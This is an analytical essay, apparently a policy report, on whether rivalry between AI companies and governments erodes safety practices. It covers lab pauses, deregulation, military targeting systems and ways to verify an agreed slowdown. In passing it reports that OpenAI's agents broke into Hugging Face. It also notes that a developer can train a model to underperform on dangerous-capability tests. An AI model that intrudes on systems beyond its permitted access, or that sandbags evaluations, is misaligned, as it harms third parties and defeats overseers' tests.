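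These estimates come from people who want a much longer pause, and the model rests on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can improve itself. The estimates also measure how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much safer the next model will be. Six weeks of work by 100 engineers is about 12 years of work for one person. If that work fixes a serious weakness, the delay could matter much more than three days suggests.

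The pauses disprove the strongest claim about competition, that no company can hold back while its rivals advance, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that competition keeps such pauses short. OpenAI said its pause hurt it competitively and argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

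Some competition also encourages safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial rivalry drives a race to the bottom but describes a "Race to the Top" that works against it. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies usually become more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own company, but the quick spread of safety frameworks after September 2023 supports it. Copying a policy takes little effort, though, and the race to the top is likely to work less well for a safeguard that takes a fifth of a company's computing power or delays a release by months.

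### Evidence from other industries

No study has yet isolated the effect of competition on safety at AI companies. There are too few companies to compare, and their rivals, technology and customers all change at once. Researchers have had more success in fields with thousands of comparable cases.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who compete to be first to publish a protein's three-dimensional shape. The biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which has objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would have seemed before anyone solved its structure. The proteins that seemed most important attracted more competitors, and scientists finished their structures faster and to a lower standard.

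To test whether important proteins were simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at scientists in large publicly funded projects, whose careers depended less on being first. The link between a protein's promise and poor-quality work was much weaker among these scientists, which suggests that the race caused much of it.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, but lenient testing exposed everyone to more pollution. The researchers compared local markets and did not assign competitors at random, so other local differences may explain part of the result.

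Neither case closely matches AI. A badly measured protein harms nobody directly, and the garages were breaking the law, whereas AI companies choose most of their own tests. But the emissions study shares the most important feature of the race models, in that people outside the transaction are harmed. Like the garages' customers, some AI customers want leniency, in their case a model that refuses fewer requests. The protein study is relevant to testing times because it found that people who fear losing a race hurry most on the most important projects.

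### American rivals or China?

Most of the direct evidence points to pressure from other American companies. Criddle's sources named Google, Meta and xAI. Google changed its review process because of OpenAI. The clauses in the two safety frameworks apply to competitors of any nationality.

The size of companies' leads suggests the same. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead gives a rough idea of how long a safeguard could set a developer back. A developer whose computing power grows 3.3 times a year, as the world's has, would make up that overhead in a little under two months. That could be most of a company's lead over its nearest American rival,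 but no more than a third of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

China matters more in arguments against a long halt. Amodei opposes a complete stop to AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland favours a pause but agrees that China limits what the United States can do alone. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. The pressure therefore seems to come from domestic rivals in decisions about weeks and months, and from China in decisions about years.

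Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing frontier AI development in the US might also slow China down, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer methods to steal. The effect would not be immediate, because a developer seven months behind would still have seven months of American progress to copy.

### Chinese, Russian and Israeli developers

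Chinese developers have made safety promises but published less about how they keep them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety teams. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had already promised at a summit in Seoul, along with 15 other companies, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but it missed the deadline.

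The most detailed Chinese framework comes from outside the leading companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It defines "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings. When the laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models, none had crossed a red line, though some had crossed a yellow one.

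The Future of Life Institute gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F for safety in July 2025. It cautioned that its criteria reward practices such as voluntary disclosure, which are less common in China, where developers are subject to government rules instead. Those rules require tests before a public launch, but much of the testing concerns political content.

Tests of models are better evidence than grades for disclosure, and CAISI and its British counterpart have found weak safeguards against hacking in several recent Chinese models. That would fit the theory that laggards take more risks, but it would also fit a simpler explanation: developers have less reason to spend money on refusals that are easy to remove from open-weight models. Developers also cannot correct these models the way Microsoft corrected Bing, because they cannot recall or restrict a model that people have already downloaded.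 Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones.

Russian and Israeli developers provide little evidence either way. None was among the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments. Neither country has a frontier model, so their models probably still lack the dangerous abilities that most frameworks cover. Russia could be a useful comparison, because sanctions have removed Sber's and Yandex's strongest foreign competitors. If competition makes developers careless, the two companies should test more thoroughly than American companies with models of similar ability, but nobody has published the comparable safety tests needed to check this.

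## Do governments loosen rules and field AI sooner to keep up?

President Trump has repeatedly cited competition with other countries as a reason to free American AI companies from regulation, but a stated reason is not always the real one. Companies lobby against rules that cost them money, some rules are badly written, and a politician who wants to remove a rule for either reason can easily cite China too. The most informative cases are those where a government changed a particular rule and named a rival as the reason.

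### American deregulation and its limits

Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025. That month he also signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with American "global AI dominance". His stated purpose was "to retain global leadership", and he named no rival.

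In July, he warned more explicitly in the foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies". TIME reports that the first part of the plan promises to "remove red tape and onerous regulation". *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the plan as a whole as a call to slash regulation and speed up deployment.

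In December Trump moved to limit state AI laws. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States with laws that the Commerce Department considers onerous could also lose some federal broadband money. He also told his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety or on states' own use of AI.

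Some of the reasons in the December order have nothing to do with rivals. Trump argued that 50 sets of rules burden start-ups and that some state laws could force models to give false answers. Lobbying may matter too. Industry supplied 37% of the AI witnesses at congressional hearings in 2025, nearly three times its earlier share, according to Stanford HAI.

US states imposed new legal duties on some AI developers in the same year that Trump promised to free developers from regulation, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Stanford HAI reports that state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills, and that the US Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. California now requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.

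### From 90 days to 30

The best evidence that rivalry weakened a particular safeguard comes from May 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the treasury secretary called an urgent meeting of bank chiefs. Officials then drafted an order asking developers to show such models to the government before releasing them. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony, explaining that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

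Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The voluntary review now lasts up to 30 days, down from 90 in the earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). China may not have been the only influence. A note from the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), says Trump reportedly rejected the draft after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

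The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the NSA use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify for review. Developers can then give the government access to those models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence. It was still a major change from the administration's hands-off approach, as Cameron (2026) points out in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The administration introduced some oversight because of alarm about one model, then reduced it for fear of losing the lead.

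A 90-day review would have shortened the public American lead of six to nine months once, by about three months at most. It would have delayed each model's release, but the developer could have kept working on the next one, so the delay need not have grown from model to model. The loss would probably have been smaller than three months, because Chinese developers would also have had to wait longer to distil the new model.

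The policy has been unsettled since. A draft order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The government had still not published its review framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, Trump has come close to making the kind of rule he said he would not.

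### Russia, Israel and Iran

Russia has also loosened its plans, but the provisions it dropped were mostly protectionist. The first version of its draft AI law allowed a model to be called "sovereign" or "national" only if Russian citizens had developed it and trained it exclusively on Russian data. Companies objected that there was too little Russian-language data and that quality would suffer. In May 2026 the government removed both conditions and let developers train on any available data (Soluyanov, 2026, *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence*). It kept security certification for "trusted" models, which are meant for government systems and critical infrastructure. Russia clearly made these changes partly to stay competitive, but they sacrificed little safety.

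Israel never had a strict AI law to relax. In *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Ethics* (2023), the innovation and justice ministries recommended leaving AI to existing regulators, such as those for banking and health, and using voluntary standards where possible. They called the aim "responsible innovation". This approach suits a country whose companies sell mainly abroad and must meet foreign rules anyway.

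Iran is still creating the bodies that would write its rules. Lawmakers said their AI bill would help the country secure a strong position in shaping the technology, according to TV BRICS's *Iran’s parliament drafts national AI bill to regulate and accelerate development* (2025). Under the bill, the new National AI Organization would build infrastructure, fund research and regulate the industry. An agency with all three jobs may be reluctant to stop a project it has funded.

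### China regulates while it races

Competing in AI does not always mean deregulating. China is the closest competitor of the United States, and its national rules on AI are more binding than the American federal ones. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a company whose public chatbot could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The chatbot's output must uphold "core socialist values". Stanford HAI reports that regulators also made the labelling of AI-generated content compulsory in March 2025.

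This disproves the simplest version of the claim, because a government can subsidise an industry, want it to win and still control it closely. It also weakens the argument that American companies need freedom from regulation because their Chinese rivals have it.

China's rules mainly protect political control, the Communist Party's greatest worry. They do much less to address the risk that a model could escape its developers' control. They also interfere little with research, since the 2023 measures do not cover models that companies develop but do not offer to the public. Regulators softened the measures before adopting them. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", while the final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy. The official principle is to give equal weight to "development and security".

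China's example therefore fits the narrower claim that rivalry puts pressure on governments to loosen rules they believe will slow their best developers. Political censorship survives because Beijing values it more than speed. Nobody has measured how much faster Chinese developers would have moved without the rules, but a shortage of chips has probably slowed them more.

### Maven and the Minab school

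A government controls the pace of adoption more directly with military AI, because it decides when to use a system. The American example is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to analyse drone video automatically. Palantir, an American software company, now supplies a version that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers choose targets.

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump’s Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children.

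Accounts of the cause differ. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

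These accounts can all be partly true. If a database still lists a building as military years after its use changed, software that ranks targets from it may work as intended and still recommend the building. An officer who checks the recommendation against the same database will approve it. The original mistake would be human, but AI could make it deadlier by leaving less time for someone with newer information to object.

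A military can check targets carefully even at speed. Checking 1,000 targets at 20 minutes each would take one analyst about 333 hours, or about 42 analysts one eight-hour shift. Only the military's own investigation can establish whether it had enough analysts with up-to-date information.

### Targeting in Gaza

The Israeli army used AI to find targets in Gaza before the war that began in October 2023. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, but that a new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. Journalists identified the system as the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack.

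Another system, Lavender, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, according to *‘Lavender’*, Yuval Abraham's (2024) investigation for +972 Magazine, which was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, although they knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. At that error rate, it would have marked about 3,700 people wrongly. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could get through the entire list in about 206 hours.

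The military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the army's rules and international law. The two sides disagree more about how officers used the software's output than about whether the software existed. Even with a rule requiring independent checks, officers could have spent only 20 seconds on each target if commanders did not enforce it. Outsiders would need the approval records to settle the dispute.

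### A rival or a war?

Not every use of AI in combat is evidence of an AI race. A useful test is whether the government would have used the system even if no other country had anything similar. Israel almost certainly would have done so in Gaza, because its army was fighting a war and wanted more targets faster, and Hamas was not a competitor in AI.

In the 2017 memorandum that created Maven, the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, wanted to keep American advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". But Maven's first task was to analyse video from the campaign against Islamic State. Competition with large powers helps to explain why the Pentagon kept paying for Maven, but not why the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in a day in Iran, which has far weaker AI than the United States.

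The two pressures have different remedies. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could ease the pressure to build such systems early. It would do little for an army already at war, which would benefit more from stricter approval rules and better data. Still, a war can intensify the race, since other armies will study Maven and may conclude that they need something as fast.

### Calls for a slower pace

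On 28 July 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could fund these tools without first deciding to slow development down.

Amodei went further in November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the laboratories. The law would let the government block risky training and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days.

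Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for example by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. The suspicion is reasonable, because in October Politico had published a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. But the November waiting period would burden companies with the strongest models most, including Anthropic, so self-interest alone does not explain that proposal well.

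The White House prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as the solution. Trump also plans a ten-member board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

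Trump's own position has shifted repeatedly. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Most consistently, he accepts safeguards he thinks impose little burden and resists those he thinks could lose the United States its lead.

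Britain is seeking a wider agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said nations should agree to keep humans in control of AI. His government will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but not Israel or Iran. The compact's four subjects are broad principles, and countries could accept them all without agreeing on when anyone must stop.

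### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, their governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American and Chinese statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term Trump now prefers. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but some experts thought such working groups could stop problems from escalating, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree*.

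An incident channel between the United States and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Beijing might mistake the breach for a government attack. A quick, credible warning could prevent retaliation. The channel would not slow AI development in either country.

A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had rejected calls to work more closely with Beijing. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments should be able to alert each other quickly if a model from either country is involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly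 who would staff an alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, argues that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is a fairly modest proposal, because China already requires assessments before a public launch and the United States has a voluntary review. The two governments could start by comparing these tests without agreeing to slow anything down.

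### What would make restraint workable

An agreement to slow down needs a trigger, a fact both sides can measure that tells them when to act. The NSA's threshold for reviewing a model can't serve this purpose because the test is classified. The alternatives all have weaknesses:

| Possible trigger | Why it might work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a model | Chips and power stations are hard to hide | Better methods need less compute for the same ability |
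| Score on a test of dangerous ability | Measures the danger more directly | A developer can train a model to do badly on it |
| A serious incident | Hard to deny once it is public | The harm has already happened |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Closest to what the July letter wants to pace | No agreed measure |

A combination would be harder to evade. Large training runs could trigger joint tests, for example, and a bad result could trigger a pause.

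Each side must also be able to check what the other is doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this for AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the records are genuine.

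Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a secret run uses 5% of the chips in a data centre, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60). If the run uses only 1%, inspectors would need to sample about 300 for the same chance.

Both sides have a reason to comply if each slows down only while the other does, since cheating would free the other to resume. This works best in small steps, such as a 30-day wait on both sides followed by a longer one, so that neither risks much before seeing how the other behaves.

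### The cheating objection

Opponents of an agreement argue that a state could sign it and carry on in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then expanded its secret germ-weapons programme.

Sampling also works only on chips that inspectors know about. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China is uncertain by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That is many times the number needed to train a frontier model, so China could declare every chip it had bought legally and still have enough for a secret programme. The November export rule may make checking harder, because it pushes Chinese companies away from rented chips, whose use Washington can see more easily.

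Inspectors need to catch only the violations that could change who leads, soon enough for the other side to respond. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries agree to stop, but China secretly continues at its old speed. China would catch up in about seven months. If inspectors found out after two months, the United States would still be five months ahead and could start again. If the United States cheated for the same two months, its lead would grow to nine months. The leader can therefore tolerate slow inspections better than the follower, even though American politicians are the ones who most often warn that China would cheat.

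This margin would shrink if AI made research much faster. A secret programme moving at three times the old speed would close a seven-month gap in ten weeks. An agreement would then need much quicker inspections, which should be developed and tested before either side depends on them.
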